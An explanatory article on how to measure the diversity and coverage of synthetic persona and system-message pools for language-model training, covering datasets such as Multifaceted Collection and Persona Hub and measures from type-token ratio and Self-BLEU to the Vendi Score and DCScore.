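# Measuring the diversity and coverage of synthetic persona and system-message pools

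## What is a persona or system-message pool, and what would make one diverse?

A persona pool is a collection of short descriptions of people, usually machine-written, that developers use to produce training data for language models. A system-message pool is a similar collection of instructions, each placed before a conversation to set how the model should behave in it. Developers build both because people want different things from the same model. Training a model to adapt to stated preferences requires many examples of them, and gathering those from real people is slow. A language model can write millions, but they may hardly differ from each other, or may differ only in ways nobody cares about, and the size of the pool doesn't show whether this has happened.

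A persona can be as short as "a moving company driver" or run to several paragraphs of biography. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), a study of personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, lists demographic facts, psychological traits and habits of behavior among the things a persona can describe. The model may have to speak as this person or treat them as the user it is helping. A system message, which many papers call a system prompt, is broader. Developers normally write it in advance, and it applies to the whole conversation. In *SyRuP*, which presents a method for making models follow system prompts more closely, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) list personas, styles, constraints and safety guidelines among the usual contents of a system message.

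A value profile describes which values a person ranks above others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) sorts each value into a band by the person's normalized score on the PVQ, a standard values questionnaire. A score above 1.0 becomes "strongly prioritize", 0.5 to 1.0 becomes "moderately prioritize", anything within 0.5 of the average counts as near average, and two corresponding bands cover the low side. The system prompt contains the bands, a definition of each value, and an instruction to give advice that fits these priorities without naming them. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) builds a profile for each of 22 demographic groups, using 5% of the data in a public-opinion question set. It estimates how strongly each answer expresses each value and combines the estimates.

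### From a pool to training data

The basic training example consists of a system message, a user's request, and a response that fits both. For example, a user might request a Python function that finds the longer of two strings. One system message describes a programming mentor who likes to show several solutions and whose audience knows the basics, so the response offers more than one function. Another might specify the shortest possible code. The model learns from the contrast between examples that share a request but have different system messages.

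Personas can also be used earlier, as the imagined author of the request. A developer asks one model to write a math problem with a chemist or a linguist in mind, and a second model solves it. The resulting training example is an ordinary problem and solution, with no persona in it. "Diverse" can therefore describe either a varied set of instructions that a model must obey or a varied set of questions that it must answer. The two best-known pools differ in this respect.

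### Multifaceted Collection

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) observed in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* that most open models had been trained with only a generic system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and handled unfamiliar ones badly. To address this, they built Multifaceted Collection, a dataset with three different system messages for every request.

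The researchers began with 1.27 million requests from five existing datasets. After removing duplicates, sampling, and filtering out requests that already carried an instruction like "you are" or "imagine", they had 65,653. They also wrote a hierarchy of things a person might want from a response, with four dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness) divided into 18 subdimensions and 107 seed values. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo received a randomly chosen set of seed values as an example and wrote a new set suited to the request, with one preference for each dimension. It did this three times per request. The same model then turned each set into a system message, imitating samples from 50 that the researchers had written by hand, and wrote a response to fit the message and the request.

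The resulting pool holds 196,956 distinct system messages. Lee and colleagues also made comparison pairs for preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse response. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the worse response in each pair for a different system message on the same request, so it may be a good answer for somebody else. Kim and colleagues trained on about 65,000 of these pairs in 2026. Any gaps in the pool carry over to the pairs.

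Lee and colleagues checked whether the hierarchy was useful by letting GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely and comparing ten samples by eye. The freely generated preferences were more specific to the topic but tended to include irrelevant ones, such as a preference about nutrition for a math problem that involved apples. Ten samples is a small test, but this problem is plausible.

The hierarchy also shapes what the pool can contain. Of the 107 seed values, 45 fall under tone, and many of those are personality words such as "modest", "talkative" and "aloof". Two concern morality: "moral and ethical" and "culturally inclusive". GPT-4 Turbo went beyond the seeds, and the final pool has 6,027 distinct subdimensions, but these are mostly preferences about how to write an answer. The scheme has no obvious place for a person who ranks religious duty above personal freedom. The requests also skew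 the preferences toward coding, because 14,779 of them (more than a fifth) come from a source of coding questions and GPT-4 Turbo tailored the preferences to the request. The labels are loose as well. For example, "Intermediate php knowledge" is filed under "expert" background knowledge.

Lee and colleagues measured the pool's diversity with ROUGE-L, a score of word overlap that runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. The three preference sets for each request make three pairs, and scoring each pair on four dimensions gives twelve scores. The average was about 0.21, which they took as evidence of significant diversity. This is evidence that the three sets for one request use different words, but they did not compare sets from different requests. Two messages written for different Python questions could therefore be near copies without changing the score.

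### Embeddings, and the billion personas of Persona Hub

Two texts can mean the same thing but share almost no words, as with "a doctor who treats children" and "a pediatrician", so researchers usually compare texts using embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, that work like coordinates. The model is trained to place texts with similar content close together. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, where 1 means that they point the same way and lower values mean less similarity. What counts as similar depends on how the model was trained, and can't be determined from the numbers themselves. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) warn in *Persona Generators* that it is hard to separate differences in meaning from differences in style using these scores.

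Persona Hub uses embeddings to decide which personas count as distinct. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built it at Tencent AI Lab in two steps, described in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. In the first, Text-to-Persona, they gave a language model a passage from RedPajama v2, a large collection of web text, and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A clinical guideline on injections yields a pediatric nurse, and a forum question about mobile games yields a gaming enthusiast. More detailed passages yield more specific personas.

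This method misses people who leave little trace on the web, and Ge and colleagues give the examples of a child, a beggar and a film's behind-the-scenes crew. They therefore added a second step, Persona-to-Persona, which prompts the model for people in close relationships with a persona it already has. The nurse, for example, leads to a sick child, a colleague and a medical sales representative. They repeated the expansion six times, borrowing the number from the idea that six acquaintances link any two people. The expansion reaches more people, but it describes them through their relationship to someone more visible, so the child is a patient and the beggar is someone a shelter worker helps.

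Ge and colleagues then removed near-duplicates in two steps. They first used MinHash, a fast method for estimating how many words two texts share, and dropped personas more than roughly 90% alike. They next computed embeddings and dropped any persona whose cosine similarity to another exceeded 0.9. After some simple quality filters, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. They compare this figure with the world's population, of which it is about 13%, but it counts descriptions, and a different similarity threshold would give a different count. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest a cutoff of 0.5 for anyone who needs only a million personas and wants them to be very different from one another.

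Most people have worked with a much smaller file, Persona Hub's first release of 200,000 personas. A table of large persona corpora in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) still lists Persona Hub at that size, although Ge and colleagues added 370 million "expert" personas in February 2025. Claimed sizes have since grown. *MatrAIx* (2026) reports 8.3 billion persona records, of which it releases one million. Builders also disagree on what counts as one persona. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea has a million records with seven descriptions each (professional, sports, travel and so on), and its documentation counts these as seven million personas, according to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026).

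### Spread out, and still missing people

Diversity is how much the members of a pool differ from one another. Coverage is how much of a stated target the pool represents, such as a list of values, a set of occupations or a sample of real people. Measuring diversity requires only the pool, but measuring coverage also requires someone to choose a target.

A pool of 500 personas who all work in one hospital can differ a good deal in job, hometown, hobbies and temper, yet include no farmers or prisoners. Conversely, a pool with one persona from each of a hundred occupations plus ten thousand near-identical software engineers covers all hundred occupations, but two members picked at random will almost always be alike.

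The first problem occurs in real pools. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) tested a panel of synthetic survey respondents whose personas were all nineteen or older. The survey counted ages ten to nineteen as teens, and only 15.5% of its teens were nineteen. The panel's estimate for teens was off by 12.3 points in one test and 13.1 in another. The paper attributes these errors to the missing ages, since the synthetic answers matched those of real nineteen-year-olds. More personas from the same source would not have helped, because they would also have been nineteen or older.

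A pool can be broad on one attribute and skewed on another. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 profiles, after a filter for near-duplicates, covering 177 countries and 575 occupations. Gender and attitude toward AI are close to balanced because the builders fixed them in advance. But the pool is younger, better educated and more digitally fluent than a representative population, with a concentration of students and technology workers.

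Authors often don't state what a pool is meant to cover, which makes its coverage impossible to judge. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, found that 43% of the papers it covered aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", and that about half mentioned no sociodemographic attributes in their main text. The problem extends beyond persona research. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine-learning researchers should measure dataset diversity instead of claiming it, says that many datasets are presented as more diverse without a definition of diversity or an explanation of how it was achieved. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) warns that a score for dialect diversity may not measure it if the score includes only a few of the major dialects.

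### Matching frequencies or reaching every type

Even with a stated target, a builder might want a pool either to match how common each type of person is or to contain every type at least once. Paglieri and colleagues call these goals density matching and support coverage.

Anyone who uses personas to estimate what a population thinks needs them in the right proportions, because the wrong mixture gives the wrong average. Pools such as Nemotron-Personas-USA serve this purpose. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes that pool as drawing on U.S. Census Bureau statistics through a statistical model of how attributes depend on each other. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), an audit of the Korean pool, argues that combinations of attributes matter as well as each attribute's share, since in Korea sex is closely tied to occupation and military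 service. A pool could have the correct number of men and the correct number of soldiers but still make too many of the soldiers women.

Stress-testing a health assistant, by contrast, requires rare, difficult users who reveal how it fails, and a pool that matches the population will contain very few of them. According to Paglieri and colleagues, the same is true of forecasting reactions to technology that does not exist yet. Training a model to follow stated preferences seems closer to stress-testing. A model trained on ten thousand requests for a friendly tone and none for a blunt one has had little chance to learn bluntness, even if those proportions match real users.

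Paglieri and colleagues give a reason to aim for reach first: if a pool covers every type, one can resample it afterwards to match any set of frequencies, but resampling cannot add a missing type. This is right, but it assumes that someone knows the true frequencies and that each region holds enough different personas to avoid repeating the same one many times.

### Three places to measure variety

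Variety can be measured in the pool's text, in the responses a model writes from the pool, and in the behavior of a model after training on it. These are often confused, partly because the same tools (word overlap, embeddings) work for all three.

Lee and colleagues' ROUGE-L check and Persona Hub's deduplication both compare descriptions with one another. These checks take little compute and can run before any responses are generated.

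Ge and colleagues also tested whether different personas lead to different outputs. They took 100 pairs of personas at each of three similarity levels (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and had a model write a math problem for each persona. Similar personas tended to produce similar problems, though the problems were less alike than the personas. The problems grew more alike when the prompt specified finance and probability. For personas with a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. Ge and colleagues conclude that the personas can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale", but a few hundred pairs is limited evidence for that claim. Embedding similarity may also overstate diversity when two problems have different stories but the same arithmetic.

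Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, found that prompts written from personas were significantly less diverse in their wording than prompts written by people. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar lack of diversity in behavior. When they put personas through a car accident with a distracted driver, those from the standard methods had different descriptions but mostly reacted alike, staying polite and cooperative however badly their car was damaged.

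The third place is the trained model, where diversity also raises the question of steerability, meaning whether the model's behavior changes in the direction the instruction asked for. Varied answers alone do not show this. Lee and colleagues gave models three different system messages for the same request and measured the overlap between the answers. Their trained model, Janus, averaged 0.23 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.28, so Janus varied its wording more. Yet GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on how well its answers fitted the messages, 4.35 out of 5 against 4.17, although GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge and may have favored its own style.

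## What do word-level measures show?

Word-level measures count how often the same words and phrases recur in a set of texts. One example is the ROUGE-L overlap score that Lee and colleagues ran on Multifaceted Collection. Builders can run these measures on a pool's personas and system messages, or on a model's responses to them, and most take little computation. They are good at detecting copied phrasing but don't show whether two instructions ask for different behavior. Text length also strongly affects most of them.

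### Counting distinct words

The type-token ratio (TTR) divides the number of distinct words in a text by its total number of words. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data*, a guide for practitioners, gives an example with 5 distinct words among 9, a ratio of about 0.55. A text that never repeats a word scores 1. Replacing a repeated word with a synonym raises the ratio, and shorter texts tend to score higher because they repeat fewer words.

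The unique n-gram ratio, often called distinct-n, is the number of different runs of n consecutive words divided by the total number of such runs. If many personas in a pool open with "a passionate professional with a knack for", the ratio for five-word runs falls even if the rest of each description differs. Some researchers add the ratios for several values of n into one n-gram diversity score, which has a maximum of 4 for runs of one to four words.

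Both ratios can describe a single text or a whole pool, and this choice can matter more than the formula. Averaging per-persona scores measures how repetitive the individual descriptions are. Only a ratio computed over the whole pool falls when two personas share a phrase.

### The effect of length

Longer texts get lower ratios because common words repeat while new ones become rarer, a pattern linguists call Heaps' law. For example, a thousand personas of 20 words each that use 5,000 different words between them would have a ratio of 0.25. A million such personas that use 200,000 different words would have a ratio of 0.01, although their vocabulary is forty times larger.

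The simplest remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), a study of models trained on machine-written text, cuts every text to a fixed length first. *SPA* (2026), which tests ways of teaching models new facts from rewritten articles, drops texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. That rule would discard nearly every one-sentence persona, so for persona pools it would be better to draw the same total number of words from each.

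The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a fixed-size window along the text, computes the TTR at each position and averages the results. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) uses a 500-token window. A one-sentence persona is too short to fill even a 50-token window, so only the plain TTR can be computed for it. Joining all the personas into one text solves this, but MATTR then compares each persona only with its neighbors, so shuffling the file can change the score.

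MATTR may not remove the length effect even on longer texts, and researchers disagree about the direction of the remaining error. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives* found lower MATTR on Reddit than on Telegram and attributed this to Reddit's shorter comments. Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, cite earlier work in which MATTR rated shorter texts as more diverse.

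Deshpande and colleagues studied what happens when developers vary their prompts to get more varied data. They had seven language models write 12,000 video scripts each, combining 120 topics with ten sets of formatting instructions and ten styles. Changing only the formatting instructions moved one Llama model's scripts between roughly 200 and 400 words. The shortest scripts scored as the most diverse on both TTR and compression, a measure of repetition explained below, so a developer who trusted either measure would have chosen the prompt that produced the shortest scripts.

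Their alternative is the penalty-adjusted type-token ratio, or PATTR, which takes a target length from the user and adds any deviation from it to the denominator:

PATTR = distinct words / (total words + |total words − target|)

With a target of 400 words, a 400-word script containing 200 distinct words scores 0.5. A 200-word script with 130 distinct words has a higher TTR, 0.65, but it is 200 words too short and scores 130/400, or 0.325. A 600-word script with 260 distinct words is 200 words too long and scores 260/800, also 0.325.

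For any text shorter than the target length, PATTR's denominator equals the target, so PATTR is the number of distinct words divided by a constant. Longer texts usually contain more distinct words, so PATTR should favor longer texts up to the target. The published correlations fit this. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with a target of 275, and 0.91 with a target of 400.

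Deshpande and colleagues also tested how often the script each measure scored highest out of ten came from the shortest quarter. If a measure ignored length, this would happen in roughly 25 to 30% of cases. It happened in 67% of cases with compression for OLMo-2-13B and 37% for Llama-3.1-8B, and in 38% and 20% with MATTR. With PATTR and a 400-word target, it happened in under 1% for both models. With a 200-word target, PATTR ranked a short script first in 65% of cases for Llama and 90% for Phi-3-medium. So PATTR lets the user choose which length to favor, and a badly chosen target can produce a stronger bias than the measures it replaces. Setting a target works for a 1,000-word essay, but system messages have no natural target length.

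PATTR scores one text at a time, so high-scoring texts could still resemble each other. To check this, Deshpande and colleagues took each measure's top 10, 100 and 1,000 scripts and measured how much the scripts in each selection overlapped. PATTR's selections overlapped less than those of both other measures in 14 of 16 comparisons for the top 10, 12 for the top 100 and 15 for the top 1,000. The researchers did not test whether human readers agree with the scores.

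The ratio depends on language as well as length. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives* left a Russian-language source out of its comparison because Russian words take many more forms than English ones, which inflates the count of distinct words. For a similar reason, the ratios of a Korean persona pool and an American one would not be comparable.

### Overlap, compression and entropy

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a pool using the other texts as references, then averages the results. A high value means the texts share phrasing. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* reports 1 minus Self-BLEU so that higher means more diverse. Self-BLEU tends to rise with pool size because each added text gives every phrase another chance to match. The number of comparisons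 also grows quickly, and the 200,000 personas in Persona Hub's first release form about 20 billion pairs.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) used Self-BLEU to compare machine-written responses with human ones and found the machine-written ones less diverse. Length could explain part of the gap, since the machine-written responses averaged 243 words and the human ones 78.5. But the paper also plotted vocabulary against the amount of text, which accounts for length, and human vocabulary grew much faster. So the difference in diversity is probably real.

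Compression ratio measures how much a pool shrinks under a file compressor such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. More repetitive pools shrink more. Papers define the ratio in opposite ways, so lower values mean more diversity for Kambhatla and colleagues but more redundancy in *SPA*. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 270 personas of 120 characters each, so it misses a near-copy thousands of entries away. Sorting the file alphabetically first brings many of these copies together. Both papers also compress the sequence of parts of speech instead of the words, which detects sentences with the same structure but different vocabulary.

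Token entropy measures unpredictability. The simple version takes each distinct word's share p of the pool and adds up −p log₂ p. It is highest when many words appear equally often. Deshpande and colleagues used a different version, in which a small language model predicts each next token in a script and its uncertainty is averaged over the tokens. The average falls as a text gets longer, because the model has more context, so they compared only scripts of similar length. Random words would score high on this and every other measure described here, so none of them can replace a check on quality.

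*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared existing diversity scores on English texts. Compression ratio, which is fast to compute, captured much the same information as slower scores that measure overlap between texts. The paper recommends reporting compression ratio, Self-BLEU and the self-repetition of long n-grams together, because the three correlate only weakly with each other.

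### Opposite values in the same words

The system messages "You advise someone who values freedom over safety" and "You advise someone who values safety over freedom" specify opposite behavior, but a pool of these two has only 8 distinct words out of 16. Replacing the second message with a paraphrase of the first, "Your client prizes liberty far above security", gives a pool in which both messages specify the same behavior and all 15 words are distinct.

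| Measure | Swapped values | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (higher = more diverse) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unique two-word runs (higher = more diverse) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Word entropy in bits (higher = more diverse) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more diverse) | 0.58 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (lower = more diverse) | 0.75 | 0 |

Every measure ranks the paraphrase pair as more diverse. Using longer word runs narrows the gap, with the swapped pair scoring 0.80 on four-word runs, but doesn't reverse it. The swapped messages differ only in which value comes first, and word counts don't reflect order. Measures that account for order detect one small change, because the rest of the sentence is identical.

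Filtering by word overlap, as Ge and colleagues did for Persona Hub, can damage a pool. The swapped messages share all their words, so a filter that compares single words would delete one of them and keep both paraphrases. A model would need the deleted message to learn the contrast.

The problem gets worse with scale. Writing the same sentence for every ordered pair of ten one-word values produces 90 messages that cover every possible ranking of one value over another. These messages contain 720 words, of which 16 are distinct, so the TTR is 0.02. A builder who saw only that number would probably discard the pool. Real preferences are more complicated than ranked pairs, but pools generated from value lists often have some of this structure. Scoring the parts that vary separately from the fixed sentence frame would measure the diversity of these pools more fairly.

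### Scoring persona descriptions one at a time

In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) applied eleven lexical measures to 600 machine-written persona descriptions of the kind product designers use to represent groups of users. GPT-4o wrote 450 of them with no length limit, and five models, including GPT-4o, each wrote 30 more with a 120-word limit. Before scoring, the researchers removed each persona's name and common words such as "the" and "and", and reduced the remaining words to their base forms. Removing common words raises TTR, so their ratios are not comparable with those computed on raw text.

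The 450 descriptions had a mean TTR of 0.72, within the 0.7 to 0.9 range the researchers counted as high, and the other ten measures were also high. Scores had almost no relation to age, gender or country, but they differed among the five models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro ranking highest overall. Sethi and colleagues conclude that current models can write lexically diverse persona descriptions.

The agreement among the eleven measures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because seven of them depend only on the number of distinct words and the total number of words. Among these seven, root TTR is always √2 times corrected TTR (their means are 10.70 and 7.57), so those two must agree.

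The study also scored each description separately. A pool containing 450 copies of one rich description would get the same high average as descriptions of 450 different people. Sethi and colleagues found that scores varied little across descriptions and took this as a sign of consistent depth and detail, but the scores of identical copies would not vary at all. They leave the selection of a diverse set of personas to future work.

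Their own examples show how little the ratio reveals about the person described. A description of a farmer who drinks to cope with isolation scores 0.59, while one of a fraternity member who becomes addicted to opioids scores 0.82. Both stories are familiar. The farmer's score is lower because his life revolves around one place, so the word "farm" recurs eight times.

### Prompts and responses written from personas

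Besides comparing persona-written prompts with human ones, Kambhatla and colleagues measured the wording of the responses that models give while playing personas. They asked models of different sizes to answer the same questions with no persona, a coarse persona or a fine-grained one. A coarse persona might be "a PR manager", and its fine-grained counterpart "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers". They also ran each condition with and without a word limit in the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

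| Condition | Compression ratio (lower = more diverse) | n-gram diversity (higher = more diverse) | Self-repetition (lower = more diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.86 | 1.59 |
| Coarse persona | 2.64 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| Fine-grained persona | 2.63 | 2.90 | 2.04 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.52 | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.48 | 3.10 | 0.70 |
| Fine-grained persona, word limit | 2.47 | 3.09 | 0.77 |

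Without a word limit, adding a persona improves the compression ratio by about 0.13. Adding only a word limit improves it by 0.25. The extra detail in a fine-grained persona improves it by 0.01, less than the reported variation of about 0.02. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical diversity, particularly in larger models, but that fine-grained detail adds very little compared with asking for a shorter answer.

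Shorter texts tend to score better on these measures whatever they contain, so the advantage of the word limit may partly reflect length. Comparing coarse and fine-grained personas under the same limit is safer, and their scores barely differ.

Self-repetition, by contrast, rises from 1.59 to about 2 when the model gets a persona, and it also rises under the word limit. One likely cause of the increase with personas is that models announce the role they are playing. Several of the sample responses open with phrases such as "As a PR manager" or "As an academic", and many answers in that style would repeat the same formula.

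The samples also show that answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. When asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama-70B recommended Palm Springs, which is several hundred miles away, whether it had no persona, the coarse PR manager persona or the detailed one. The three answers use different sentences, and the PR manager who works with influencers mentions loving the architecture.

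### Finding templates and near-copies

These measures are most useful for finding unintended repetition. A generator model may begin half its personas the same way, reuse one closing sentence, or return an old description with the city changed. Searching for long repeated n-grams finds these repeats quickly, and compressing the sequence of part-of-speech tags detects sentence structures that recur with different nouns. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* comes with an open-source tool, diversity, that computes the scores and extracts the repeated text.

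The extracted text is usually more informative than the score, because someone has to decide whether a repeated phrase matters. "You advise someone who values" may be a harmless frame around different instructions. If hundreds of personas share "is passionate about making a difference in the community", the generator is probably using a stock trait as filler, and the builder may want to rewrite the generation prompt. Whether repeated wording harms a model trained on the pool depends on the training as well as the text.

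Word-level scores are comparable only between pools with the same language, text processing and amount of text. Under those conditions, a sharp drop in several measures between two versions of a pool is good evidence that the newer version is more repetitive. A high score shows that the wording varies, but a thousand paraphrases of one preference can also score high.

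## What do embedding-based scores show, and how do they mislead?

Embedding-based scores can detect paraphrases, which word counts can't. A builder computes an embedding for each persona or system message, then applies a formula that summarizes how far apart the embeddings are. The score can mislead because some formulas give high scores to pools made of a few tight clusters, and because an embedding model can place two instructions close together even when they require opposite behavior.

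### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest formula averages the distance between every pair of texts. A pool of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if d(i, j) is the distance between texts i and j,

mean pairwise distance = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

With embeddings, the distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity, so two unrelated texts are at a distance of about 1.

The mean pairwise distance can be higher for the less varied of two pools. Suppose four texts lie on a line at 0, 0, 1 and 1. Two of the six pairs are at distance 0 and four are at distance 1, so the mean is 4/6, or 0.667. If the texts are instead spread evenly at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the six distances add up to 10/3 and the mean is only 0.556, even though this pool has no duplicates.

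Mean pairwise cosine distance has a related problem. If a pool has n embeddings of length 1 and their average has length L, the score is n(1 − L²)/(n − 1). Two pools of equal size with the same L therefore get the same score, however their members are arranged. The score also flattens quickly as the number of distinct kinds of persona grows. In a large pool split equally among m kinds, with identical texts within each kind and zero cosine similarity between kinds, the score is about 1 − 1/m. Ten kinds score 0.90, fifty score 0.98 and a hundred score 0.99.

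### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, showed this flattening on toy data and proposed an alternative based on ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species. A forest with four equally common species has an effective number of four, and the number falls toward one as a single species takes over. The Vendi Score extends this to items that nobody has sorted into species. It takes four steps:

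1. Compute a similarity for every pair of texts, with 1 meaning identical, and write the results in an n × n table K.
2. Divide every entry of K by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting table. Each eigenvalue gives the share of the pool that lies along one independent direction, and the shares add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, and raise e to that power.

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

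The similarity function must never produce a negative eigenvalue, and cosine similarity meets this condition. If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the similarity between every two texts is 0, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At a similarity of 0.8 they are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325, and the score is 1.38. At a similarity of 0.2 they are 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.673, and the score is 1.96. So the similar pair counts as a little more than one text, and the dissimilar pair as nearly two. The pool of m unrelated groups described above gets a score of m, so doubling the number of groups doubles the score.

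The Vendi Score also responds to how attributes combine. Suppose a pool has four system messages, each with a topic (health or travel) and a priority (freedom or safety). Two messages have similarity 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. A pool with all four combinations scores 2.83, while a pool with two copies of "health, freedom" and two of "travel, safety" scores 2.00. The mean pairwise distance is 0.667 for both. Combinations matter for persona pools because a generator may produce plenty of farmers and plenty of religious people but make every farmer religious.

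With cosine similarity, the Vendi Score can't exceed the number of values in each embedding, because that number limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero. If a model produces 384 values per text, the score can't go above 384, however large the pool is. The formula also gives two texts the same score whether their similarity is 0.8 or −0.8, and two embeddings pointing in exactly opposite directions score 1, as if they were duplicates. Text embeddings rarely have strongly negative similarities, so this mostly matters to builders who design their own similarity function.

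The Vendi Score needs no reference set of real people's texts, so it is easy to apply but can't show whether a pool resembles real people. Researchers have also built measures meant to predict training results, including NovelSum and a Vendi Score computed from gradients instead of embeddings.

### Giving more weight to rare or common personas

A few rare personas barely change the Vendi Score of a large pool. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, addressed this with a family of scores that differ in one setting, the order q:

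Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Smaller orders give more weight to rare items, and larger orders give more weight to common ones. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so only the largest share counts.

An earlier example had one persona from each of a hundred occupations plus ten thousand near-identical software engineers. If personas in the same occupation count as identical and those in different occupations as unrelated, the scores are:

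| Order q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 100 | 60.9 | 3.9 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

All six numbers describe the same pool. The 100 reflects its coverage of occupations, while the 1.11 is closer to the variety in training data drawn at random from the pool. A builder who reports the score at only one order should state which order it is.

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. They based this on image generators, where low orders detected rare kinds of image and the infinite order was the most sensitive to copies. Order 0 is rarely useful for real embeddings, because small differences between texts make nearly every eigenvalue nonzero. Order 2 is convenient for very large pools because the score equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity, which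 a builder can estimate from randomly drawn pairs without computing eigenvalues.

### DCScore

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, turned diversity into a classification problem. Each text becomes its own category, and the score, DCScore, adds up the probability of assigning each text to itself instead of to one of the others. The probabilities come from the similarities k:

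P(i, i) = exp(k(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(k(i, j)/τ)

DCScore = Σᵢ P(i, i)

A varied pool has texts that are hard to confuse, so the probabilities are high. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as running from 1 for identical texts to n for distinct ones, but whether it gets near n depends heavily on τ. For two texts:

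| Temperature τ | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A DCScore can't be interpreted unless its temperature, τ, is also reported. At τ = 1, a thousand texts with no similarity to one another score only 2.7. At τ = 0.01, even a fairly similar pair counts as two fully distinct texts.

Zhu and colleagues tested DCScore on text classification and story completion data that they generated with two Llama 2 models. They varied the models' sampling temperature, which is separate from τ and makes output more random as it rises, from 0.2 to 1.2. They then checked whether each measure ranked the resulting datasets in order of temperature. DCScore's rank correlation with sampling temperature was between 0.98 and 1.00 across eight settings, where 1 means identical order. When they lowered τ, the correlation fell and sometimes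 became negative, probably because at a very low τ nearly every text that isn't a copy counts as fully distinct, so the datasets' scores barely differ.

The Vendi Score did about as well as DCScore on this test, but so did distinct-n, a count of unique word sequences, at 0.97 to 0.99. Raising the sampling temperature changes both wording and content, so the test doesn't show that embedding scores capture meaning better than word counts do.

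Three people compared datasets for diversity, and DCScore's correlation with their ranking was between 0.79 and 0.90. The correlation was lower where many texts began with the same content. The judges ignored these shared openings, but the openings still affected DCScore. The same thing could happen with system messages, which often share a frame such as "You are an assistant who". As with word-level scores, removing the frame before scoring should help.

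### Which measures behave as intended?

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 embedding-based measures into four families in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Distance-based measures summarize pairwise distances, and geometry-based ones measure the size or spread of the cloud of points. Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi Score and DCScore, describe how evenly the texts are distributed. Graph-based measures connect the texts into a network and measure the network. They also found the names confusing. For example, "Remote-Clique" means the sum of pairwise distances in one earlier paper and the mean in another.

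The EmbDivBench benchmark tests whether a measure rises when diversity rises. It separates diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). For each component, it has sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that component increases. In the variety sequences, the number of categories grows from 10 to 50. The balance sequences start with one category holding half the items and end with a uniform distribution. The disparity sequences always have 50 categories, but the number of broad groups they come from grows from 10 to 50. One version of the benchmark uses simulated points, and the other uses English Wikipedia sentences, with article topics as categories and broader subject areas as groups.

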